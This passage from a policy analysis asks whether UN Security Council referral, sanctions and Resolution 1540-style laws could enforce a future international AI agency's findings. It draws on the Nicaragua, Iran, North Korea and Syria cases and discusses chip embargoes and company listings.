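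The next day President Ronald Reagan signed a law authorising more aid to the contras. The American delegate told the UN Security Council about the law during the debate and argued that nothing in the Charter could create consent to the Court's jurisdiction where a state had given none.

The draft before the UN Security Council in October 1986 was mild and contained no sanctions. Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago and the United Arab Emirates sponsored it. It noted that the United States was still financing military activities against Nicaragua, called for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment, and asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed. The United States vetoed it on October 28. The vote was again eleven to one, with three abstentions.

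The case resembles a referral from an AI agency in important ways. An independent body had examined the evidence and found a violation. More than enough Council members wanted the violator to comply, but the veto blocked even a request that it do so. A permanent member would probably oppose a draft containing penalties at least as strongly.

The comparison has limits. Eleven members supported a call to comply, but some might have opposed sanctions, so the case does not prove that the veto saved the United States from punishment. We also can't know whether the United States would have obeyed a resolution. Its argument about consent might be harder to make against an AI agency if it had signed a treaty that expressly gave the agency authority to rule on violations, though it could still dispute what the treaty meant or withdraw from it.

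### Russia's complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention, 2022

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Article VI lets a state that suspects another of a violation complain to the Security Council, which can start an investigation. During the negotiations over the convention, some governments proposed that the permanent members give up their veto over such investigations, but the proposal failed.

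Nobody used Article VI until 2022. After invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council in March that the UN knew of no such programme. In September, 89 states took part in a formal consultation in Geneva but did not agree on a conclusion. Russia lodged its Article VI complaint on October 24.

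It also submitted a resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would investigate and report by November 30. Both the accuser and one of the accused would therefore have helped to run the inquiry. The investigation would have been the first of its kind, but Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) noted before the vote on November 2 that the draft was unlikely to win enough support.

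Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes and received two, so it would have failed even if nobody had voted against it. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records why the elected members abstained. Ireland, Albania and Norway said that Russia had not provided credible evidence, and Brazil said that the conditions for an investigation had not been met. Mexico also found the evidence lacking, and doubted that a commission could do the work in 28 days. Norway also thought it "deeply problematic" that the state making the complaint had written the resolution on it.

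The vote shows that an accused permanent member will vote on whether to investigate itself, even where there is a good argument that the duty to abstain applies. It does not show that a veto protected a guilty state, because the complaint was weak and the Council would have rejected it anyway. The United States could therefore have abstained without risking an investigation, but doing so would have set a precedent that others might have used against it later.

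If seven more members had supported the draft, the same three no votes would have defeated it. The veto was thus available but unnecessary.

The case also offers some support for building an AI agency. Several governments abstained partly because they had only Russia's word for what had happened, and India and Brazil called at the meeting for a binding verification system. Inspectors with their own evidence would make it harder for Council members to dismiss a sound complaint and easier to reject a false one. They would help a complaint win nine votes, which Russia's failed to do, but they would not remove the veto that defeated Nicaragua.

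### Does a public veto carry a cost?

Defenders of referral can reply that forcing a permanent member to veto in public is itself a punishment. The government has to oppose fourteen other states and explain why, and since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto. A government that expects this embarrassment might settle the complaint early or decide not to break the rules.

The Nicaragua case gives this reply little support. The American veto in July did not stop Reagan from signing the aid law in October or the United States from casting a second veto ten days later. The second draft resolution won no more votes than the first. Vetoes were also too common at the time for one more to attract much attention. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* lists eight American vetoes that year, five of which the United States cast alone. One of the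 others, cast with Britain and France in April, defeated a draft about American air strikes on Libya.

On November 3 the General Assembly adopted its own resolution, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), which urgently called for full and immediate compliance. The vote was 94 to three, with 47 abstentions. The United States never paid the compensation the Court had said it owed, and Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991 under a new government friendlier to Washington.

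Congress did refuse further military aid to the contras in February 1988. International criticism may have contributed, but the Iran-Contra scandal is a much better explanation. Officials had secretly used money from arms sales to Iran to fund the rebels. The scandal became public in November 1986, and it involved American law and politicians in a way that a UN vote did not.

The 2022 case can't show how much a veto politically damages the country that casts it, because no veto was needed. If the case damaged anyone, it was Russia, whose accusations several governments publicly called disinformation. A public vote can embarrass the accuser instead of the accused, so an AI agency would need strong evidence before it tried to force a veto.

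With AI, the embarrassment of a veto would depend on what the government had said before. The United States told the Council in September 2025 that it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. Less than a year earlier, under a different president, it had chaired a Council debate on AI and taken a warmer view. A veto would now fit its stated policy and might please its supporters at home. The United States would also not be unusually isolated in objecting to a UN role. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI in November 2026 by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union.

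A veto might do more political harm to China than to the United States. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so vetoing the UN's first serious attempt at enforcement would look hypocritical, particularly to the developing countries whose support China seeks. China could limit the damage by arguing that the agency had acted without consensus or had interfered in its internal affairs.

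A veto would draw the most criticism if the AI model had already hurt people in other countries, because allies would then find it harder to abstain as Britain and France did over Nicaragua. A breach of a computing limit would rarely cause that much anger, since the harm would still be hypothetical when the Council voted. The accused government would weigh some bad publicity against a model that might give it an economic or military lead. It could also warn the other members privately that it would veto any draft, and they might decide not to hold the vote.

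## Does referral still discipline smaller states?

Of the 193 UN members, 188 have no veto. A supporter of a nuclear-style AI agency can therefore accept that referral would not work against the United States or China but still want it because it could keep dangerous AI from spreading further. The nuclear system works this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and its defenders point out that only four others have them today.

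### The nuclear record

The IAEA's Board has found six states in non-compliance and reported all six to the Security Council. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) traces each case up to 2015. None followed the orderly process set out in the agency's Statute.

| State | Reported | What the Council did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme; the United States and Britain still invaded in 2003 |
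| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; the report was for information only | A new government had revealed the breach itself |
| North Korea | 1993, 1994, 2003 | Called for compliance in 1993; no sanctions until 2006 | Built nuclear weapons |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed Libya's decision to disarm | Gave up its programme after talks with the United States and Britain |
| Iran | 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006 | Accepted limits in a 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018 |
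| Syria | 2011 | Nothing | Israel had already bombed the suspected reactor; Syria kept inspectors away from it |
| Iran | 2026 | Met in October to hear the IAEA's director | At war, with inspectors shut out of the bombed sites |

The cases of Romania and Libya provide little evidence about punishment, because both countries had confessed. Romania's new government asked for an inspection in 1992 after discovering that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium. Libya announced in December 2003, after months of secret talks, that it would disarm. UN sanctions over the bombing of airliners, in force for most of the 1990s, may have helped persuade Muammar Gaddafi, but Libya had not been referred over its nuclear program.

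The Council imposed disarmament on Iraq in April 1991, just after the country had lost a war and three months before the IAEA Board made its finding in July. The Council gave inspectors far greater access than an ordinary agreement allows, which shows how much power it has when no permanent member objects. But because it acted before the Board did, the case doesn't show that an inspector's report can prompt the Council to act.

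That leaves North Korea, Iran and Syria, whose governments resisted inspectors in peacetime. The table also can't show how many governments obeyed because they feared a referral. Most countries never wanted nuclear weapons, so the small number of violators is weak evidence of deterrence. The record is more useful for judging what happens after deterrence fails.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its plutonium did not match its account of when the material was produced. In February 1993 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency saw American satellite photographs of a suspected waste site, the first time a government had shared intelligence with it in this way. North Korea called the pictures fake, refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the treaty.

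On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions. China and Libya voted against. The Council received the report five days later and issued a mild statement of concern. In May it passed a resolution that "called upon" North Korea to comply but, because of Chinese opposition, did not demand it. Findlay describes the Council's members as deeply divided.

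The Board reported North Korea again in June 1994, and the country left the IAEA. A deal with the United States that October froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The deal did more than either referral, but it collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its final withdrawal from the treaty. The Board reported it a third time in February 2003, but the Council could not agree on what to do.

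North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on October 9, 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the first referral.

China and Russia voted for these sanctions and for every further round up to 2017. North Korea carried out five more tests in that period. The last rounds banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its oil imports. Its recorded exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018. Its arsenal nonetheless stood at around 50 warheads by 2025, according to outside estimates.

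Sanctions may have kept that number down. They failed in their stated aim of making North Korea give up its weapons, and they came too late to prevent the first one. If the Council waited for proof as dramatic as a nuclear test before acting on AI, that proof would probably be a disaster.

### Iran from 2006 to 2015

Iran is the best case for referral. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear sites. The Board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with twelve abstentions, but did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. The second vote was 27 to three with five abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour.

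The Council issued a statement in March, and in July it gave Iran a month to stop enriching uranium. In December it banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and companies involved. It added three more rounds of sanctions by June 2010. Brazil and Turkey voted against the last round, but as elected members they had no veto. Russia and China had bargained to soften the drafts and then supported them.

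Iran kept enriching uranium, and its stock of centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, grew from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. American and European measures against its oil and banks did the worst economic damage in 2012, cutting its oil exports by roughly half. In July 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, ship out most of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, the other parties lifted most of the sanctions.

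It is hard to say how much credit the referral deserves. UN sanctions gave other governments a legal reason to join the pressure on Iran, and Russian and Chinese support for the sanctions left Iran with fewer governments to turn to for help. But the Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and the deal let it continue at a low level. The most damaging measures also came from outside the Council. Referral seems to have helped produce a useful compromise after nine years, but the United States abandoned it less than three years later.

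Nine years is a long time in AI. Even in the ten months between Iran's referral and the first sanctions, a company could train and release another model.

### Syria in 2011

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. American intelligence suggested it was a nearly finished reactor for producing plutonium, built with North Korean help. Syria said it was a military site with no nuclear purpose, cleared away the debris and refused to let inspectors return after a single visit in 2008. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

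On June 9, the Board voted 17 to six to find Syria in non-compliance and report it, with eleven abstentions and one member absent. It was the Board's most divided vote on non-compliance up to that point. Hibbs (2011), who was in Vienna that week, describes the delegates' doubts in *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*. Delegates objected that the IAEA's conclusion was "very likely" rather than certain, and that Syria had never formally refused a special inspection because the IAEA had never demanded one. Many also asked how a bombed building could threaten international peace.

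Politics outside the nuclear question mattered too. NATO was bombing Libya under a Council resolution, and Syria was violently suppressing protests. One ambassador told Hibbs that the referral was "meant to further the goal of regime change". The United States considered a softer text that would have delayed the report to New York, but found that it would win over only one more country.

Russia and China had voted against the referral in Vienna, and Hibbs predicted that they would block it in the Council. The Council took no action. Syria's next government promised full access to suspected sites in 2025, after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad.

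Data centre inspections would raise similar doubts about evidence. Inspectors might conclude that a company had very likely trained a forbidden model, but the company could have deleted the logs and moved the model elsewhere. Governments that wanted to abstain could then easily cite the missing evidence.

### Protection by a patron

Syria had no veto, but it had a patron, a permanent member willing to use or threaten its veto on Syria's behalf. Russia did this most openly over chemical weapons. In 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, created a team of investigators to identify who was using them in Syria. In April 2017 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that condemned a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun and required Syria to hand over its flight records. On October 24 it vetoed a resolution to renew the investigators' mandate, and two days later they reported that the Syrian government was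 responsible for the attack. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the team's work ended.

These vetoes blocked a penalty and shut down the body that was producing the evidence, so later accusations were less well supported. An AI agency set up by its own treaty would be safer from this than a team created by the Council, because no veto could abolish it.

Russia became North Korea's protector long after the Council had begun to punish North Korea. A UN panel of experts had tracked breaches of the sanctions since 2009. By 2023 Russia was short of ammunition for its war in Ukraine and was getting it from North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The sanctions remained, but the UN no longer had independent experts to report who was breaking them.

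Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. The team publishes its findings without needing anyone's permission. But it has no UN mandate and consists only of the United States and its allies or partners, which makes its reports easier for other governments to dismiss. France has suggested it will study how to enforce the Iran sanctions, and Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions a similar outside team as one possibility.

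Russia voted for ten rounds of sanctions against North Korea before it began protecting the country. Designers of an AI agency therefore cannot assume that a state without a protector when a treaty begins will still lack one later.

### Iran again, in 2026

On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, which passed 23 to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

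The complaint was partly about uranium traces at several undeclared sites, which Iran had never explained. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance over them in June 2025. The complaint also covered Iran's refusal since then to let inspectors into the facilities that Israel and the United States bombed later that month. Before those attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, and the IAEA could no longer say where that uranium was.

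A second war had also begun on February 28. In *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported that observers considered the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". Iran's ambassador argued that the fighting made safe inspections "materially impossible".

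FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) makes a case for voting anyway, arguing that the vote made clear that Iran must meet its obligations despite the attacks. FDD, a Washington research institute, favours a hard line on Iran and wants the United States to continue its naval blockade. Upholding Iran's obligations is a reasonable aim, but the United States is enforcing them through the blockade in place of the Council.

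Events at the Security Council soon justified the pessimists. The day after the referral, Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the two countries were already opposing an effort to revive the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran. On September 17 they vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts, although eleven members voted for it. The panel existed only formally, because the Council had never approved its members. Most of the old UN sanctions had returned in 2025, but Russia called their return illegal. It also argued that the Council had closed the Iranian nuclear file, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

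The Council discussed the referral on October 27. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, asked Iran to grant access "without any further delay", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. He had been asking for this for months.

Iran was referred to the Security Council in 2006 and again in 2026, and had no veto either time. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the Council followed the 2006 report with demands and then sanctions. In 2026 the Board's majority was only slightly smaller, and Iran was much closer to a bomb. The important difference was that Russia and China voted for the first referral and against the second. The war had hardened their position, but their relations with the West had been worsening for years before it began.

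### How often do UN sanctions work?

Nuclear cases are too few to support a general rule about sanctions. The largest study of the UN's sanctions record is by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, which the Geneva Graduate Institute hosted from 2009 to 2016. More than 50 scholars and policy practitioners took part, according to the institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. They studied sanctions aimed at particular people, organisations or goods, rather than embargoes on a country's whole economy.

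The researchers divided all 23 sets of targeted country sanctions that the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014 into 63 episodes, starting a new episode whenever the Council substantially changed the sanctions or their purpose. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, an early report from the project, describes a database with more than 280 variables for each episode. They include how many months the Council took to act and, according to the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019), whether a permanent member was directly involved.

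The Consortium judged each episode against three possible purposes: coercing a government into changing its behaviour, constraining it by cutting off money or supplies, and signalling that it has broken an international norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, report that sanctions succeeded in coercing only 10% of the time and in constraining or signalling 27% of the time.

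Another database, from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, gives a higher success rate, about one in three. It covers almost 200 cases, many of them sanctions by individual countries, and measures success differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither figure is evidence that a government will usually back down.

These figures probably understate what sanctions can do. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, and a government that gives in to a threat never enters the database. But if the accused state has a patron that everyone expects to veto sanctions, the threat isn't credible.

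Most UN sanctions concern civil wars, so the percentages don't apply directly to AI. The conditions for success are a more helpful guide. Sanctions work better when the target depends heavily on trade with the countries imposing them, and they succeed nearly half the time when that trade exceeds 10% of the target's economy. Clear, limited demands and several kinds of pressure at once also help. Around 40% of successes come in the first year, because governments later find other suppliers and adjust.

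An embargo on AI chips would meet some of these conditions well. Very few countries can make advanced chips, and a demand to admit inspectors is easy to understand and check. The embargo could also constrain a developer whose government refused to give in, because each new model usually needs more chips or newer ones. But a government planning a violation could stockpile chips first.

Monitoring is the weak point in enforcing UN sanctions. The Sanctions & Security Research Project, an American research programme, lists a committee of experts among the conditions under which UN sanctions are most likely to succeed. Russia has ended that kind of monitoring for North Korea and, with China, for Iran. Smugglers have already brought many chips into China, so a chip embargo without monitors would fail to stop many shipments.

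### The over-limit training run in a smaller state

The earlier example can also be set in Brazil, which has no veto and no permanent member committed to defending it. A company there uses 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a model, three times the agreed limit. The Council imposes the same chip embargo as in the South Korean version, to last until the government admits inspectors.

Brazil would have good reason to comply. The company could not make its own chips, and Brazilian banks and exporters would worry about what the Council might do next. The threat alone might be enough to persuade the government. If the government refused, the company could keep using its existing chips for several years and would still have the model it had already trained, but it would struggle to train a much larger one under the embargo.

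If the same company were in the United Arab Emirates, in a data centre that an American firm helped to build, the evidence, the breach and the board's finding would be the same as in the Brazilian case. But an embargo would cost that firm business and harm an American partner. Washington might call the evidence inconclusive and warn the other members that it would veto sanctions. They would probably settle for a statement asking both sides to cooperate, or hold no vote at all.

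China or Russia could protect a customer of its own in the same way.

A patron may also choose to restrain the state it protects. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a reactor that could have supplied a weapons programme. Both governments depended on the United States for their defence, and it did not need the Council in either case. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from the Emirates faster than the Council could act. But enforcement would then depend on what Washington wanted, not on what the agency had found.

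The size of the training run makes the Brazilian version less likely than the Emirati one. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so the company would need about 870,000 of them running for 100 days. That is more than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A country could hardly acquire that many chips without help from the United States or, perhaps one day, China. The states best able to break the limit would tend to be those whose success matters to a great power.

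Countries without such support could more easily train a smaller model. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only about 2,900 H100s for the same 100 days. It would fall well below the limit in this example, but a model of that size might still be dangerous if designed for hacking or biology. The agency could write a stricter rule for such models, but an embargo would be a poor way to enforce it because a few thousand chips are easy to hide, rent or smuggle.

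Referral would therefore be most useful against the fairly narrow group of states that need to import many chips but have no permanent member to veto on their behalf. A means of stopping these states is worth having, but an agency that can stop only them will leave much of the danger unaddressed.

### Rules for the weak

Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, called the 2026 referral "the epitome of double standards in today's world", Rudaw reported. The United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and then sponsored a complaint that inspectors could not visit them. The bombing does not explain the uranium traces, which inspectors had been asking about for years beforehand. But the objection to double standards has support well beyond Iran. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises are also the Council's five permanent members.

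The treaty gave the other states a promise that the five nuclear powers would pursue disarmament, and it let everyone keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. All five still have nuclear weapons, and at least one, China, has been building more. A country asked to accept limits on AI might reasonably doubt a similar promise.

AI restrictions could also be more burdensome than nuclear ones. A country without nuclear weapons can still generate nuclear power, but a country barred from training frontier models would have to buy access to foreign ones for its companies, hospitals and armed forces. If the supplier withdrew access during a dispute, the country would have no equivalent replacement.

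Unequal treatment can occur before a case reaches the Council. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and, years earlier, separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Council. The Board had previously reported Romania over 100 milligrams of plutonium. The practical difference was small, because both countries had come forward themselves and the Board reported Romania only for information, but governments that suspect favouritism can still point to it.

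The usual answer is that an unfair rule can still make everyone safer. If ten more countries could build a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the risk would grow even if the United States and China never accepted any limits. A small state has as much to fear from a neighbour's dangerous model as the United States does, and probably has fewer ways to protect itself.

The leading powers also have a common interest in stopping newcomers. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear states. In the Council, Russia and China voted with the West against Iran up to 2010 and against North Korea up to 2017, despite their ties to both countries. Washington and Beijing might do the same if a third country began training a model that both considered dangerous.

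That common interest is weaker when newcomers are also customers. American companies want to sell chips and cloud services abroad, and Chinese companies want foreign developers to build on their models. Each government may worry that a country it punishes will turn to the other for technology. The two would probably agree most easily to act against an isolated state that buys little, or against a narrow danger such as biological weapons, because neither gains much by ignoring such cases.

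The fairness complaint also affects the agency's votes. Findlay notes that support for non-compliance findings fell with each major case from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011. Brazil, India and South Africa all abstained on Syria. An AI agency would need governments like these to join, admit inspectors and vote against other countries that broke the rules. In return, they could ask for cheap access to computing power and models, along with a guarantee that no supplier could cut them off for political reasons. The United States and China would have to give that guarantee, and the Council could not make either of them keep it.

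## Does referral reach companies, smugglers and armed groups?

The Security Council can also act against companies, smugglers and armed groups, and the permanent members often agree about these even when they disagree about states. On September 4, 2026, the committee that runs sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida updated its list (UN Security Council press release, 2026). The change was routine, but all five permanent members had to accept it. Less than two weeks later, Russia and China vetoed the panel of experts on Iran.

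An AI agency could use this agreement if its founders let it report companies and individuals to the Council, whereas the IAEA's Board reports only states. The Council could then order every state to pass laws against what the offenders were doing, or put particular people and companies on a sanctions list.

### Laws that every state must pass

Before 2001 the Council mostly gave orders about particular countries and conflicts. On September 28, 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which orders every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them safe haven. The resolution has no end date. It doesn't define terrorism, and some governments have used the laws they passed under it against political opponents. A resolution against "dangerous AI" would be open to the same abuse unless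 it set a measurable threshold or listed the forbidden uses.

The closer model for AI is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through private firms in several countries. Existing treaties mainly bound governments and left private traders to national laws, which were often weak. Resolution 1540 forbids states to help non-state actors get these weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, move or use the weapons, or to finance any of this. Finally, states must control related materials through secure storage, border checks, export licences and penalties.

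According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the American draft circulated among the five permanent members for months before other states saw it. Several governments complained that a body of fifteen was making law for the whole world. Drafting an AI resolution this way would let the United States and China settle its terms between themselves, but the countries they left out might put little effort into enforcing it.

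Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that Resolution 1540 requires no sanctions or other enforcement mechanism, and that the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted. Punishing a government that ignores the resolution would take a new Council decision.

### How well states have carried out Resolution 1540

The most recent comprehensive review, finished in late 2022, put implementation at 56%, about 6% higher than in 2016. The committee keeps a table for each country, with a field for each measure the resolution calls for, and Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) explains that 56% is the share of all those fields that contain an entry. A state can fill the field on export controls by citing a law that its customs officers never apply. The committee warns, in the UN Security Council's *1540 Matrices*,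 that the tables are not a tool for measuring compliance.

Implementation also varies widely between kinds of law. Brewer (2024), in *Resolution 1540 (2004) and Proliferation Finance*, reports that implementation of the ban on financing weapons had reached 88%, up five points from 2016. Only about 58% of states had rules on financing exports and trans-shipments (goods that pass through one country on their way to another), and that share had hardly changed. Brewer, who once coordinated the committee's experts, concludes that governments give these controls a low priority. Many states could implement the ban on financing weapons with terrorist-finance laws they already had, while trade controls require trained officials and regular inspections. Chip smuggling is a trade problem, so the 58% figure is probably the better guide to how widely states would implement an AI resolution.

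The resolution called on every state to submit a first report within six months. Twenty-one years later, eight of the 193 UN members had still not reported, according to the UN's summary (2025) of a Council debate that August. At that meeting, the American delegate accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training events and conferences, including ones on synthetic pathogens, and accused China of blocking the committee's programme of work for 2025. China rejected the charge. The members agreed on a programme for 2026, but MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British statement to the Council in March 2026, complained that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping the experts from outreach events.

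Resolution 1540 still gives governments that want to stop traffickers a legal basis for doing so, and they can ask for help drafting their laws. In November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council unanimously extended the committee's mandate for ten years (UN, 2022). But a smuggler needs only one country with lax controls, and after two decades many countries still have them.

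### How the Council lists a person or company

To have a target listed, a state sends a sanctions committee the name, identifying details and a statement of the case. For the Islamic State and al-Qaida list, the committee's other members have ten working days to object. If none objects, every UN member must freeze the target's assets, bar listed individuals from entering or passing through its territory, and stop any supply of arms to the target.

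The freeze covers more than bank accounts. States must also prevent anyone from making "economic resources" available to the target. The Council has long applied this ban to internet hosting for al-Qaida, and similar wording could stop cloud companies from renting computing power to a listed AI developer.

Security Council members can fail to agree on a sanctions listing even when it concerns terrorism. Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group based in Pakistan, has been on the Security Council's sanctions list since 2001. India tried from 2009 to add the group's leader, Masood Azhar, but China, a close partner of Pakistan, blocked the listing until May 2019. A country that will protect the head of a listed terrorist group for ten years could easily do the same for a chip dealer.

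In a more encouraging case, the committee on North Korea listed 21 shipping companies in March 2018 for helping the country evade sanctions. Two were in mainland China and three in Hong Kong, and China did not block the listings. Permanent members do sometimes allow companies on their own territory to be listed, but these firms were small and had broken sanctions that China itself had voted for.

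A person on the Islamic State and al-Qaida list can appeal to an independent Ombudsperson, who gathers information and recommends whether to keep the listing. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them takes the question to the full Council. On other lists, a target can petition a UN office called the Focal Point or go through a government. Under the UN Security Council's *Procedures for Delisting*, a government that receives a petition reviews the case and consults the state that proposed the listing. It may then ask the committee to remove the name, but a single objection can block the removal.

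These safeguards would be important for AI companies because a mistaken listing could destroy a business, and the evidence might come from secret intelligence. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that European governments had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the al-Qaida list, without giving him a chance to see or answer the case against him. A technology company could bring a similar challenge and afford very good lawyers. Listings would be easier to defend in court if an agency published its inspectors' findings.

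### What an AI resolution might require

The Council has no equivalent of Resolution 1540 for AI. The table gives an illustration of what one might contain.

| Problem | What every state would have to do | Nearest duty in Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | License exports and re-exports of advanced chips, check the final buyer and punish false declarations | Export, trans-shipment and end-user controls |
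| Theft of model weights | Make it a crime to steal, sell or knowingly run stolen weights, and require developers to protect them | Laws against acquiring weapons; physical protection of materials |
| Unlicensed training | Forbid training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations without a licence, and require data centres to report very large customers | Laws against developing weapons; accounting for materials |

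The individual measures are already familiar in AI policy writing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states could cooperate to keep AI chips and model weights from "rogue actors", much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty united powers to keep nuclear material from terrorists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds limits on the open release of high-risk models, and suggests developing models that run only on particular hardware, so that stolen copies would be hard to use.

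Theft has its own row because it undoes the advantage of controlling chips. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A group that could not assemble hundreds of thousands of chips might still be able to run a stolen model.

A Chapter VII resolution would have one clear advantage over a treaty because it would directly bind countries that stay outside the treaty. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on its members to "dissuade and prevent" dangerous development in those countries. Under a resolution, a company could not escape the rules by moving to one of them.

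Resolution 1540 may already cover a few AI systems. Its trade controls apply to technology on a state's own control list that someone could use to design a biological weapon, and a government could add a model built for designing pathogens. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, objects that the resolution does not account for intangible, dual-use AI technologies, which is true of most of these technologies. A model that can break into computer networks, for instance, is dangerous but has no necessary connection with the weapons the resolution covers. The Council would need a new resolution to cover such models. Russia would probably resist stretching the existing text, since it told the Council in August 2025 that the 1540 committee should not take on digital development and information security.

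China has good reason to oppose the row on chip smuggling. The best-known smuggling routes supply Chinese buyers in breach of American export controls, and China is very unlikely to vote to make every country enforce American law. It used the same August debate to call for lifting restrictions on peaceful technology for developing countries. A resolution might pass if it covered only chips going to armed groups and unlicensed developers, and excluded sales that are illegal only under American law. But it would not address the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI believes smugglers have already taken into China.

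### Companies in the United States and China

The companies most able to build frontier AI are private, but their home states have vetoes. The American or Chinese delegate could therefore block a listing of OpenAI or Alibaba, first in the sanctions committee and then in the full Council. The shipping case of 2018 is weak evidence that they would allow one. China could tolerate sanctions on a few small shipping companies, but a leading AI developer is valuable to its country's economy and possibly to its armed forces.

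A general law would be harder for the two powers to escape, at least formally. Resolution 1540 binds the United States and China as fully as it binds Malaysia, and an AI version would too. Both might vote for such a resolution if it matched rules they already had or wanted at home. But each state would write and enforce its own domestic law and decide which companies received a licence.

The wording of Resolution 1540 would make this easier still. It defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. If an AI resolution copied that definition, the United States or China could approve a company's training run and then argue that the resolution did not apply to it. An AI agency would have to challenge the approval itself, which would mean bringing a case against a government that could veto any Security Council action.

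A firm in a third country is much more exposed to sanctions. Suppose a trading company in Malaysia buys advanced chips under false names and sells them to a militia abroad. No permanent member has an obvious reason to defend the company. Once the committee lists it, banks must freeze its accounts and suppliers must stop dealing with it. The owners might start again under another name, but they would first have to find new banks and suppliers. But if the buyer were a large Chinese or American developer, its government might block the listing to keep investigators from tracing the chips to the developer.

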